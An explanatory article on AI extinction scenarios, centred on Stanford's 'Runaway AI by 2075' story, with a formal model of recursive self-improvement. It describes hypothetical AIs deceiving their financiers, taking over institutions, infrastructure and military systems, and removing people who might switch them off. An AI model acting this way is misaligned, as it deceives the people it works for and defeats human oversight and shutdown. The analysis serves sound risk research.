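# Runaway AI as an extinction scenario, and how its effects on nuclear, biological and geopolitical risk can be modelled

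## Extinction scenarios and the study of cascading risks

Human extinction means the death of every living person. The review *Extinction of the human species* gives the usual academic view that extinction may seem unlikely but nobody can rule it out, and that people have added their own dangers to the natural ones, including nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered biology. Because human extinction has never happened, researchers cannot study its risk by counting past cases, as an insurer does for house fires.

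Some researchers therefore write extinction scenarios, which are accounts, with dates and causes, of how humanity might end or come close to it. In a few of these, AI escapes human control and makes other dangers, such as war or disease, worse. The Stanford Cascading Risks Study, whose main results were published in 2023 and 2024, includes one called "Runaway AI by 2075", along with four others about climate, war, synthetic biology and the collapse of a booming world economy.

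### What a scenario study is

A scenario study builds several possible futures from stated assumptions, usually without giving them probabilities. It claims that if certain things happen, others will follow, whereas a forecast claims that something will happen, preferably with a probability and a date, and events prove it right or wrong. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (Undheim and Ahmad, 2024), the main modelling paper from the Stanford project, models "a set of if-then conditions" and does not set out to predict. If 2075 turns out nothing like its scenarios, that alone will not refute them. A critic has to show that an assumption is impossible or that the consequences do not follow from it.

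A risk assessment estimates how likely a danger is and how much harm it would do. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a research agenda on the worst outcomes of climate change, breaks any risk into four parts: the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability, and the response. For a new virus, these would be the virus itself, the people it can reach, how ill it would make them, and what governments and patients do about it. Kemp and colleagues add that a thorough assessment would also cover how risks spread and amplify one another and how human reactions aggravate them, though they concede that this is harder to do. Scenario writers often take up these interactions, because a story can follow a chain of events through several fields for which nobody has joint probabilities.

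The boundary with fiction is the least clear of the three. Novelists and scenario writers both invent events, but a scenario writer should state the assumptions and give a cause for each development, while a novelist can choose whatever serves the plot. Some projects combine the two. Grist, an environmental news outlet, described how an ecologist and a policy analyst gathered 25 experts, including novelists, to map possible climate futures, then turned the results into a game called *Survive the Century*. Other researchers let players make the decisions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, and reported recurring patterns, such as the destabilising effect of races between AI developers.

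Scenario planning has a long record outside the study of extinction. *In search of better methods for the longitudinal assessment of tech-derived X-risks* (2024) compares five long-running efforts, including those of the oil company Shell, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US National Intelligence Council. It credits them with basing their narratives on strong data, sticking to plausible futures without "wild cards", and planning how to engage people with the result. The second practice is, almost by definition, hard to follow in an extinction scenario. Undheim and Ahmad also repeat a complaint from the literature that the field suffers from "methodological chaos", and they note that readers often cannot tell whether a scenario is based on any numbers. In their own paper, they try to supply those numbers.

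### The terms

General AI is AI that can do most intellectual work, across fields, at or above human level. Runaway AI is general AI whose growth in capability or influence people can no longer stop or reverse. It need not be conscious or hate anyone. Undheim and Ahmad write of AIs with "the capacity of general intelligence" but give no formal definition, so these are working definitions for reading their story.

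A cascade is a chain across different systems in which one harmful event makes others more likely or worse. In a small example from Kemp and colleagues, a cyclone destroys power lines, and a heat wave then kills people who have no cooling. The extra deaths are an interaction effect, the damage two events do together beyond the sum of what each would do alone.

Terms for the size of a disaster need more care because writers use them interchangeably. A global catastrophe is serious worldwide harm to humanity from which recovery is possible. Kemp and colleagues set the threshold at the loss of 25% of the world's population (about two billion people today), together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food, over years or decades. They admit that this threshold is partly arbitrary.

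An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects short of extinction, such as survival under a permanent tyranny. Kemp and colleagues call the usual definition "deeply ambiguous" because people must first agree on what counts as humanity's long-term potential. Extinction does not have this ambiguity. A disaster that kills 80% of humanity is a global catastrophe, and it becomes an extinction only if the remaining 20% die too. Undheim and Ahmad call their five stories extinction scenarios, but they explain that they model a steep downward spiral towards possible extinction, which may stop short of it.

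### From disasters to extinction

The idea of a cascade comes from people who study floods, earthquakes and power cuts. *What are cascading disasters?* (Alexander and Pescaroli, 2019) traces it to the 1980s, when Kenneth Hewitt and his colleagues argued that the root cause of a disaster is vulnerability, such as weak buildings, poverty or dependence on a single power line. They saw the hazard itself, such as an earthquake, as only the trigger, whereas earlier researchers had treated it as the cause. According to Alexander and Pescaroli, an escalation point forms where several vulnerabilities overlap, and the secondary effects can do more damage than the original event. The earthquake off northeast Japan in March 2011 killed about 100 people, while the tsunami that followed killed at least 19,360 and led to the release of radiation at Fukushima.

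The eruption of the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull in April 2010 shows how a modest trigger can cause widespread disruption. Ash drifted over Europe, and authorities grounded civil aviation at 70% of the continent's airports for almost a week. About 8.5 million passengers could not travel, and demand for trains, ferries and hotel beds far exceeded supply. Hospitals could not fly in bone marrow for transplants, and both airlines and growers who relied on air freight lost heavily. Mani, Tzachor and Cole (2021), in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions*, put the cost to the world economy at US$5 billion. They compare this with the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which was 100 times greater in scale but caused economic losses of about US$740 million in 2021 money. The smaller eruption cost over six times as much because its ash blew across a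 busy junction of air routes.

Undheim and Ahmad cite this eruption as one of their precedents, and it is good evidence for one part of their case, that the size of the first event is a poor guide to the size of the damage. But flying resumed and the chain of effects ended, and no cascade on record has led to human extinction. Undheim and Ahmad acknowledge that their scenarios lie far beyond what disaster researchers normally handle, and that any one of the five would exceed the magnitude scale Alexander devised for cascading disasters. The step from stranded passengers to the end of humanity is therefore only a loose analogy.

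The meaning of "cascading" also changed. Alexander and Pescaroli distinguish cascading impacts, which disrupt critical infrastructure and the organisations tied to it, from compound risks, which include events that merely happen at the same time, such as an earthquake during a spell of intense cold. Undheim and Ahmad include both kinds. They define cascading risks as "connected, overlapping risks, forming cumulative, co-causal chains of events", but their research question asks how many *co-occurring* hazards would put the world on a path to extinction. Two disasters in the same decade may share no cause, so each of their combined scenarios raises the question of whether one event brought on the other or the writers simply placed them side by side.

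### The Stanford study

Trond Arne Undheim, a research fellow at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, designed the study and wrote most of what came out of it. The home page of the initiative's *Stanford Cascading Risk Study* lists Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine, as principal investigator. Undheim first described the project in September 2023 in the proceedings of a Stanford conference, and the paper with Ahmad followed in March 2024. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, paid for that paper with a grant and also recommended $1.5 million over two years for the initiative's teaching on such risks.

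*Scenarios 2075* (Undheim, 2023) lists an unusually broad mix of methods: a literature review, scenario planning, case studies, focus groups and interviews, a board game, a taxonomy of risks, growth indicators projected to 2075, and a modified Delphi survey. (In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's answers in between.) Undheim calls this triangulation, and the hope is that the methods will not share the same faults. The survey was open to futurists, scientists, activists, executives and students, among others, and participants could volunteer for a three-hour session of discussion and play. Most readers of the project will know only two of its products, the five narratives and the 19 indicators that Undheim and Ahmad used to quantify them.

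The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Cascading Polycrisis Showdown 2040* is a call for 25 volunteers to experience a cascade of crises in a seven-hour role-play, with each hour representing a day. In the scenario, runaway AI, a severe pandemic, climate collapse, world war and a stock market crash all occur within days of one another. Participants give up their phones and work shifts in Stanford's emergency operations centre.

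Undheim's underlying argument is that researchers who study AI, pandemics or nuclear war separately miss the damage caused when these risks amplify each other. In a companion essay, *The Emergence of a Cascading X-Risks Paradigm Steeped in Transdisciplinarity* (2023), Undheim adds that several "merely" catastrophic risks could combine to endanger the foundations of society, even if none would do so alone.

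Studying risks separately can understate the chance that they occur together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a great war and a severe pandemic each have a 10% chance of happening in some period. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If a war raises the chance of the pandemic to 50%, the chance of both is 5%. Two specialists who each got their own figure right and then multiplied them would understate the chance of both by a factor of five. The calculation also leaves out any interaction effect on the death toll.

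Others in the field share the worry. *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, from ALLFED, a charity that plans how to feed people after global disasters, describes a combination of threats as perhaps the greatest threat of all. Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025) states that the prevailing ways of modelling entangled global systems are inadequate. If the tools for measuring interactions are poor, Undheim's argument that the interactions matter most is hard to test, and the factor of five above could as easily be 1.2 or 9. Specialist work also remains necessary, since nobody can estimate how a war would change the odds of a pandemic without knowing a good deal about pandemics. Undheim and Ahmad likewise write that their results are no reason to stop worrying about single risks, and they favour a portfolio of measures, especially those that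 reduce several risks at once.

### Five stories, six dimensions

Each of the five narratives has a summary of about 130 words, which survey respondents read, and a version of about 1,000 words, which became a video.

"Growth and collapse" begins with nearly thirty years of exponential growth in technology, finance and prosperity. In the modelled version, this growth comes largely from fusion power. An explosion linked to a new energy technology then sets off a worldwide contraction that escalates into extinction.

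In "Climate cataclysm", half of the biodiversity of the 1850s has been lost by the 2050s, when famine, extreme weather, war and disease begin to reinforce one another. By 2075 the Earth has no clean water and little food. A fifth of the 2025 population remains, and the survivors are on course to die out within a few decades.

"World war" opens in 2055 with a regional war that devastates the world's two most powerful nations and causes the largest nuclear standoff ever. Within three months, its effects spread worldwide, including financial collapse, nuclear winter and a sudden fall in population.

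"Synthetic biology unleashed in the wild" concerns engineered compounds that escape from a laboratory in 2047, disrupt photosynthesis and get into drinking water. A second leak in 2067, from a Mars laboratory in Florida, speeds up the damage, and attempts to contain it fail.

In "Runaway AI", AI changes abruptly around 2050. Social groups that finance it and share its apparent aims help it to become unstoppable.

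Undheim and Ahmad put one disruptive force at the centre of each of their five scenarios: governance for the war, ecology for climate change, economic growth for the boom and bust, and technology for both AI and synthetic biology. These categories overlap a little, since fusion power makes the growth scenario partly about technology. The researchers say the five scenarios represent "commonly held assumptions" among experts and the public about the most significant risks. That is a reasonable way to choose scenarios for a survey, but it isn't evidence that these are the five most likely routes to extinction.

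Undheim and Ahmad's project opposes studying risks one at a time, but it starts with one force per story so that a reader can see what each force does before a second one complicates the picture. They then combine the stories, first in small groups and then all together. Even the single-force stories show effects in several areas, as when the war ruins banks and the climate as well as armies.

To track the spillover, Undheim and Ahmad describe every scenario along the same six dimensions: science and technology, governance, the economy, social dynamics, ecology and health. Social dynamics, the vaguest of these, includes public acceptance of a technology, panic and social movements. All six change in the war scenario. Weapons production advances technology from 2055, while secrecy restricts open science from 2060. Fighting pollutes whole regions and panic spreads. Nuclear winter causes mass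 starvation, and in 2070 world output drops by an amount equal to 80% of its 2025 level. Governments across the industrialised world collapse, and the economy stagnates instead of recovering.

Undheim's 2023 paper has five dimensions, called "disruption factors", with business in place of the economy and no separate entry for health. By 2024 he had six. *Dyadic risk mechanisms* (Undheim, 2024) uses them to name 36 basic interactions, one for each pairing of a dimension with itself or another (6 × 6). He thinks these pairs are the smallest links from which larger cascades grow.

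Undheim and Ahmad also assume that timing affects the dimensions differently. They expect a technological shock to do most harm if it comes early in the sequence, and early action on governance and social problems to lessen the harm that follows. They assume that ecological damage depends heavily on how close together the shocks come, because nature might recover between them. They treat health as a less severe source of risk, apart from deaths, although deaths are central to a study of extinction. They made all of these assumptions before running any numbers.

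## How the runaway AI story is put together

"Runaway AI by 2075" is a short history told by someone looking back from that year. This account relies on the published summary, which is five sentences long, and on the assumptions that Undheim and Ahmad added when they modelled the story in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative offers this story and four others on the web page *Extinction Scenarios for 2075* "to inspire discussion". Because Undheim and Ahmad also built a model on this one, the difference between what they explained and what they only asserted matters more than it would in a discussion prompt.

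### From ordinary AI to a new ruling class

For a few decades after 2025, the AIs in this story lack general intelligence and are "far from sentient". Undheim and Ahmad slow AI progress further when they combine this story with the climate one. The world economy shrinks through the 2030s, and AI research stalls in a "winter" because deep learning, the method behind today's leading systems, needs more computing power and energy than the world can afford. The AIs still run away eventually.

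In Undheim's scenario, all of the world's top 100 supercomputers contain quantum processors by 2045. These chips use quantum physics to do some calculations much faster than ordinary chips. Around 2050, "unforeseen changes" begin in the supercomputers. Undheim mentions the processors and the changes in the same sentence, which suggests a link, but he doesn't say what changed or that the processors caused it.

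He stresses "alignment" rather than hardware as the cause, writing that the runaway became possible because the AIs were aligned with social groups that paid for their development and agreed with their aims. AI safety researchers normally use "alignment" to mean getting an AI to do what its makers intend. Here it means that the AIs and one part of humanity share the same aims, and Undheim and Ahmad leave open which side adjusts to the other. In the modelled version, they call the AIs' partners "elites". When they add climate collapse, the partners include criminal networks and rogue states, and the AIs gain access to secure computer networks around the world.

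Their most concrete description of losing control is in the "monster scenario", in which all five disasters happen. Elites turn powerful AIs into weapons and give them full access to infrastructure, military systems, government, financial networks and the internet. People then lose control of the resources they depend on, mostly because the AIs know more about the weak points of these systems than any team of human experts. The AI story would be easier to follow if it included this passage.

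Between 2050 and 2075, AIs take over key institutions and attempts to stop them fail. By 2070, the governing class is an "AI/human cyborg constellation" with an IQ above 250. IQ tests usually have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, which no test can measure. The number is best read as "far cleverer than anyone". The economy gains billions and later trillions of dollars, but only particular elites enjoy the fastest growth. Social conditions improve more slowly, and conflicts between states increase dramatically.

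### What the story leaves unexplained

Undheim refers to the AIs' "intentions and agenda" without saying what they are or where they came from. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives the usual answer, which rests on two theses from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and goals vary independently, so a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a superintelligent AI would try to preserve itself and remove obstacles whatever its goal was. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because it can turn their atoms into paper clips.

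That could account for the agenda, but it makes the human allies harder to understand, since hardly anyone would knowingly fund the paper-clip machine. Perhaps the financiers misread the AIs' aims, or the AIs deceived them, or the aims suited the financiers but were ruinous for everyone else. Better methods for finding out what an AI is trying to do would help in the first two cases, but would do little if the financiers knew what they were funding.

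It isn't clear why regulation fails, either. Undheim and Ahmad assume "full AI acceptance by 2050" and, in the same sentence, failed attempts to block AI after 2050. It is hard to see who would try to block AI if acceptance were full. In the climate combination, they write that global regulation "fails again and again" and suggest that governments busy recovering from disasters have little money or attention left for the next threat. That explanation doesn't fit the AI story on its own, in which governments face no such disasters and the economy is booming.

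The biggest gap in Undheim's story is that it doesn't explain how humans go extinct. The summary ends with AIs becoming "unstoppable" as a "hybrid collaboration" with people. Humanity is not extinct if it has a partly human ruling class, which presumably rules over other people. If that rule were permanent and bad enough, it would be an existential catastrophe, but extinction would take a further step that Undheim does not describe. His narrator, who speaks as "we", is still alive. The monster scenario doesn't supply the step either, since scattered indigenous communities survive it relatively unharmed.

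The 145 experts in Undheim's 2023 survey did not consider 2075 a relevant date for human extinction, but they were strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond.

Scenario writers can make gaps like these easier to spot. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, varies whether automated AI research makes capabilities grow fast and whether one actor or many control development. Each scenario has a list of assumptions and two endings. In "Plateau", in which AI runs into technical limits, the endings diverge at a single training run that uses five times the computing power of any public model. If the run disappoints, investors pull out and AI becomes an ordinary tool. If it succeeds, rivals learn the methods, one of them releases a powerful system openly, and a wave of automated hacking follows. A reader who doubts the second ending can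 see which events to question. The closest equivalent in Undheim's story is the decision to finance the AIs, but he doesn't say when it happened or who made it.

### Two stories of a sudden end

Kasirzadeh calls the familiar kind of AI disaster "decisive", meaning an existential catastrophe that comes as an abrupt, large-scale event. Two well-known examples from 2025 are AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, and the story in Part II of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists AI 2027 and earlier work by Yudkowsky among the accounts in which AI systems seize control rapidly.

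AI 2027 opens in summer 2025, according to a video about it transcribed by the note-taking app Coconote. An AI arms race between the United States and China plays a large part in the story and brings confrontation within countries as well as between them. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) summarises the plot as leading to a decision near the end of 2027, after which humanity may or may not die out. The story reaches this turning point in about two and a half years, while Undheim's AIs take 25 years to become dangerous. Its actors are also easier to believe in, because two rival powers have an obvious motive to race each other, whereas the only motive Undheim's social groups have is that they agree with the machines.

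The title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* summarizes the story in Part II. Somebody, no matter who, builds an AI far more capable than people, and everyone dies. In *One Extinction Scenario*, an online companion to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they did not mean the story as a prediction. Each choice they made in writing it may seem plausible, but it does not take many to make any particular path very unlikely. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a story has six steps, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have occurred, the whole sequence has about a 12% chance.

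Their defence is that an outcome can be easier to predict than the route to it. A beginner who plays a chess champion will lose, though nobody can say in advance which moves will decide the game. At several points in the story, they give more than one option to show that all of them end badly. This works only if there is a separate reason to think the other routes end badly too, and the rest of the book has to provide it.

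The same defence doesn't work for Undheim's story. By his own account, the runaway became possible because particular groups backed the AIs, so events might have gone differently without that backing. He and Ahmad can fairly reply that they offer if-then conditions, not probabilities. But the story depends on many steps, which is a reason to be cautious about treating it as a likely future.

### Death by accident and death on purpose

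Critch and Tsimerman wrote their taxonomy because people who hear that AI could cause extinction often ask, "But how?" They use the word "omnicide" for the killing of all or almost all humans, and they sort cases by who intended it. The five categories are omnicide that nobody intended and omnicide intended by states, by other institutions, by individuals or by AI itself. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the first of them, so the categories don't overlap. The taxonomy covers every possible omnicide but leaves out extinction through falling birth rates, because nobody is killed.

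In the accidental case, language models handle most business correspondence in many industries by 2026, and from 2027 humanoid robots do laundry, accounting and deliveries. People befriend the robots and start to argue about whether they are conscious. In more and more places, some robots gain the same legal rights as humans. Politicians promise to follow the advice of AI systems, which are better at policy and at avoiding scandals, and in some countries AIs later hold office. In 2030, robots join the workforce as legal persons, and they soon become the main producers and consumers in the world economy.

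Landowners then earn more by covering their fields with solar panels for machines than by farming them. Food runs short, and pollution in some regions rises to levels that poison people but don't harm robots. People protest, but they have no economic power and few votes. Some turn to violence, and machines kill them as pests. Most of the rest starve within a few years. The whole process takes perhaps a decade and results from a long series of decisions that made commercial or moral sense at the time.

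In the case of war between states, automation makes countries self-sufficient, so they trade less, come to see each other as expendable, and prepare for war. AI-controlled fleets of tens of millions of drones guard the borders, and leaders who want to look tough write "red lines" directly into the software. When one side crosses a line, the other side's drones attack at once, and that attack crosses another line. Leaders find the process hard to reverse, and any who try look weak to their own voters. The drones keep fighting even as the people they defend die out. Critch and Tsimerman give no dates, but the final escalation is clearly much faster than the slow starvation of the first case. They count the extinction as intentional because somebody meant to kill some people, even though nobody meant to kill the whole species. They take this rule from homicide law, where the intent behind one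 killing extends to the unplanned deaths that come with it.

Both cases include a physical cause of death, which Undheim leaves out. A third case comes closer to his hybrid elite. Robotics companies become so self-sufficient that their employees are more loyal to them than to their countries, while legislatures split along party lines and pass no rules. Fighting breaks out between companies and governments. In desperation, one company releases lethal pathogens for which only its staff have a vaccine, hoping to bargain for safety. The bargaining fails, and most of humanity dies within months. In this case, a human faction with powerful machines brings about something near extinction, and the scenario includes a reason why regulation fails.

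Undheim's story currently fits none of the taxonomy's five categories because nobody in it kills humanity, on purpose or otherwise. If the hybrid class let everyone else starve through neglect, the story would count as an accident. If the class set out to remove them, it would fall under institutions, or possibly under AI itself. The two versions would call for quite different precautions.

### The slow route and an objection to it

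Kasirzadeh herself proposes a second kind of disaster, which she calls accumulative. In her hypothesis, AI causes a series of less severe disruptions over a long time. Together they weaken society's resilience, until a further shock triggers a collapse from which society cannot recover. Most writers treat these disruptions as problems of AI ethics. They include misinformation, loss of privacy, unfair automated decisions, malicious use and damage to political or economic stability. She compares the process to climate change, in which emissions that seem minor individually add up to a major problem.

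In a later version, which Jedlička summarises, she calls the combination a "perfect storm" and lists its parts under the acronym MISTER: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Insecurity covers digital attacks, biological threats and the loss of reliable knowledge. The actors are the companies, governments and individuals who build and use ordinary AI systems, so no superintelligence has to seize power. The end state is an irreversible collapse of society, which need not kill everyone.

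She describes this as a "boiling frog" scenario, after the frog that supposedly stays in slowly heated water until it dies. Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects more or less that real frogs tend to jump out. Jedlička directs this objection at both Kasirzadeh and an account of "gradual disempowerment" that Jan Kulveit and colleagues published in 2025. In their account, people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and politics as AI becomes better than they are at running all three.

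Jedlička argues that both accounts contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In a real society, some reactions would slow the process. Textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI, and the next people to lose their jobs may include skilled professionals who know how to organise. Adoption of AI will also be uneven, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

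People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Jedlička gives the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of superhuman AI could cause an upheaval before any such AI exists, and that upheaval could redirect or even stop AI development. He calls this a "social singularity", to distinguish it from the technological singularity, the hypothetical threshold at which AI progress transforms the world.

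The critique is partly right. It is hard to believe that the public would watch its institutions decay for decades without a fight, so any scenario that depends on this is less likely than it looks. Uneven adoption also seriously weakens Kulveit and colleagues' account of a "global and permanent" disempowerment, because a global loss has to happen everywhere. In Undheim and Ahmad's scenario combining AI and climate collapse, for example, the few places that avoid total chaos are those that still do most things without computers. Such places might not last, though, if their neighbours were much richer and better armed.

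The critique is weaker against Kasirzadeh. Her hypothesis requires accumulating damage and then a shock that society can't absorb, and neither requires a calm public. A violent struggle over AI, which Jedlička considers plausible, could add to the damage or even be the final shock. To show that resistance makes a collapse less likely, he would need evidence that it usually prevents more damage than it causes. The history of the machine-breakers doesn't provide that evidence, since he concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before any unrest interrupts it.

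Whether resistance works probably depends a good deal on timing. In Critch and Tsimerman's machine economy, people resist only after employers and politicians have stopped needing them, and they lose. The screenwriters, by contrast, went on strike while studios still needed scripts. Jedlička's objection is strong if resistance comes early enough, but neither he nor Kasirzadeh can say when it will come.

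This objection applies less to Undheim's story than to Kasirzadeh's, because people in Undheim's story take sides. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" (AI companies, their employees, and the service and infrastructure firms that depend on them for income) opposed by "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their jobs or their autonomy. Adding a bloc like that to Undheim's story would give its social groups the motive they lack. Undheim and Ahmad also assume that the other side loses every time for 25 years, and the bloc would not explain why.

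## The technological tipping point

In Undheim's scenario, an abrupt change around 2050 begins a 25-year period in which nobody manages to stop the AIs. At least three different things could have happened then: the AIs became general, they began to improve themselves at a growing rate without outside help, or people lost the ability to take back the power they had given to AI. Stories about runaway AI often merge these into one moment, though each could happen without the other two.

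### Three thresholds

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that it could design even better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) dispute that this is certain. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so even a machine as good as the best of them might improve more and more slowly. They prefer the term "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that AI is enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power.

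Self-improvement could also come before general AI. Improvements to an algorithm's efficiency are unusually easy to check, because a researcher can measure whether the new version needs less computing. AIs might therefore become very good at this narrow job, and keep getting better at it, while improving slowly at work with no clear measure of success.

Whether people can withdraw AI's power depends largely on arrangements outside the machine. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", their name for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let humanity halt AI development on demand. A country without such arrangements might come to rely on ordinary AI for its payments and power grid, and find that turning it off would do too much damage. Even a far more capable AI would still be under control if people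 could shut down the computers it ran on.

Undheim and Ahmad imply that general AI arrives around 2050, writing that earlier AIs lacked general intelligence and that this then changed. They never mention self-sustaining improvement, and the massive economic growth they assume from 2050 could come from the wide use of AIs that had stopped improving. In their scenario, humans lose control gradually rather than in a sudden takeover in 2050. The process runs from the first failed attempts to block the AIs to the hybrid ruling class of 2070, and the AIs' human allies contribute much to it.

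### When improvement sustains itself

A small model gives the condition for AI research to speed itself up. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research a fixed stock of computers can do with it. Let R be all the research that has gone into the software so far. Set both to 1 at the start, and assume that

S = R^r

The exponent r is the return to research. If r is 2, doubling the accumulated research makes the software four times as good. The model then assumes that AIs do all the research, at a rate proportional to S, and that the hardware is fixed.

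To double S, the AIs must multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the software is now twice as good, so the AIs work twice as fast. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the length of each doubling compared with the last:

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

This is less than 1 whenever r is greater than 1. The figures below are illustrative and assume the first doubling takes 12 months.

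| r | New research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Length of the first four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 12, 14.3, 17, 20.2 |

Even in the top row, every doubling takes 41% more research than the last. Progress speeds up because the AIs' working speed grows faster than the difficulty of the work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) likewise argues that technological progress in general can accelerate even as each improvement takes more effort. It also sets a demanding test for recursive self-improvement, requiring the gains to continue through a whole sequence of systems that each help produce the next.

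Taken literally, the top row has doubling times shrinking so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen, and treats such a result as a sign that some factor outside the model must become dominant first. Models of this kind can still be a good guide to the early part of the curve, which might cover a very large range of capabilities.

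The outcome then depends on r, whose value is uncertain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a study of software research in general by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which found that returns may be high enough for runaway growth, but the evidence is inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide and extend below 1 in two of the subfields (to 0.73 and 0.38).

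Estimates of r may be too high or too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers in a field, which is a rough proxy. Computing power was also growing quickly over the same years, so some of the progress they credit to research may have come from bigger computers, in which case r would be lower. However, most estimates leave out the gains developers make after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

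Using the averages of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that if AIs did all the research, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. With a starting doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

Unlike the model above, their formula lets research output grow faster than the number of researchers, so that twice as many researchers would produce about 2.6 times as much. Economists usually assume the opposite because, as Ord explains, researchers duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. If twice as many researchers produced only twice as much and r stayed the same, each doubling would take about 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take nearly two years. So this assumption affects the timetable fairly modestly, whereas an r of 0.8 would remove the acceleration altogether.

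### Computing power and experiments

In the model, the AIs turn better software directly into more research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, if expert-level AIs need as much computing power as today's systems. They say the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. But these AIs would have to share the same computers for their experiments, which take a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other runs that did not directly produce a released model.

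A high r is not enough by itself to make software progress accelerate. Suppose that queues for computers mean each doubling of software raises the pace of research by only 41%, instead of 100%. With r at 2, each doubling also needs 41% more research than the last, so every doubling takes the same time. If the pace of research stopped rising altogether, each doubling would take 41% longer than the one before.

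The limit is less severe if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't know whether experiments must grow this way. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but they may learn little from them about what works at the largest scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster at the frontier (by a factor of 2.5 a year) than at small scale (1.5). If some improvements help only on bigger computers, better software on fixed hardware would eventually stop helping.

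Training time can also limit how fast AI improves. Ord calls the time it takes an AI to produce its successor the "generation time", and shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. The largest training runs can now last three months or more. In the example with r at 2, the sixth doubling would take about two months, less than one such run. If every doubling needed a new three-month run, progress would settle at four doublings, or a sixteenfold increase, a year. That would still be very fast, and developers may get round the limit by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained. Ord also describes growth that is faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in a finite time, so the world could still change very quickly without a mathematical singularity.

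A burst of self-improvement might also end when AIs run out of problems they are good at solving. If two processes each use half of a system's computing power, and AIs make one of them need almost none, the whole system becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such bursts "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where answers are easy to check, as in making an existing model run faster, and less in designing a new kind of model.

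Over a longer period, the hardware would not stay fixed. Better AI brings in money, which buys more chips and data, which make AI better still. This loop is slower because factories and data centres take years to build, but it could keep progress going when software alone could not. The financiers in Undheim's story would matter here because they could fund more computers when there was a shortage.

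### The evidence of 2026

AI already does much of the work inside the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Code is a poor measure of research, though, because somebody still has to decide what to build. Anthropic therefore publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its own models complete with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic acknowledged in its September post on the index that it had used its own models to make the ratings.

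If all the tasks had to happen one after another, making 26% of them instantaneous would speed up the whole process by only 35%, so a 26% share does not mean that AI is a quarter of the way to self-improvement. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues, growing AI participation does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement. Sustained self-improvement depends on whether each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next.

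METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AIs, which is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. Chan and colleagues note that the horizon doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the faster trend continues, by mid-2028 AIs will be able to complete projects that take people several months.

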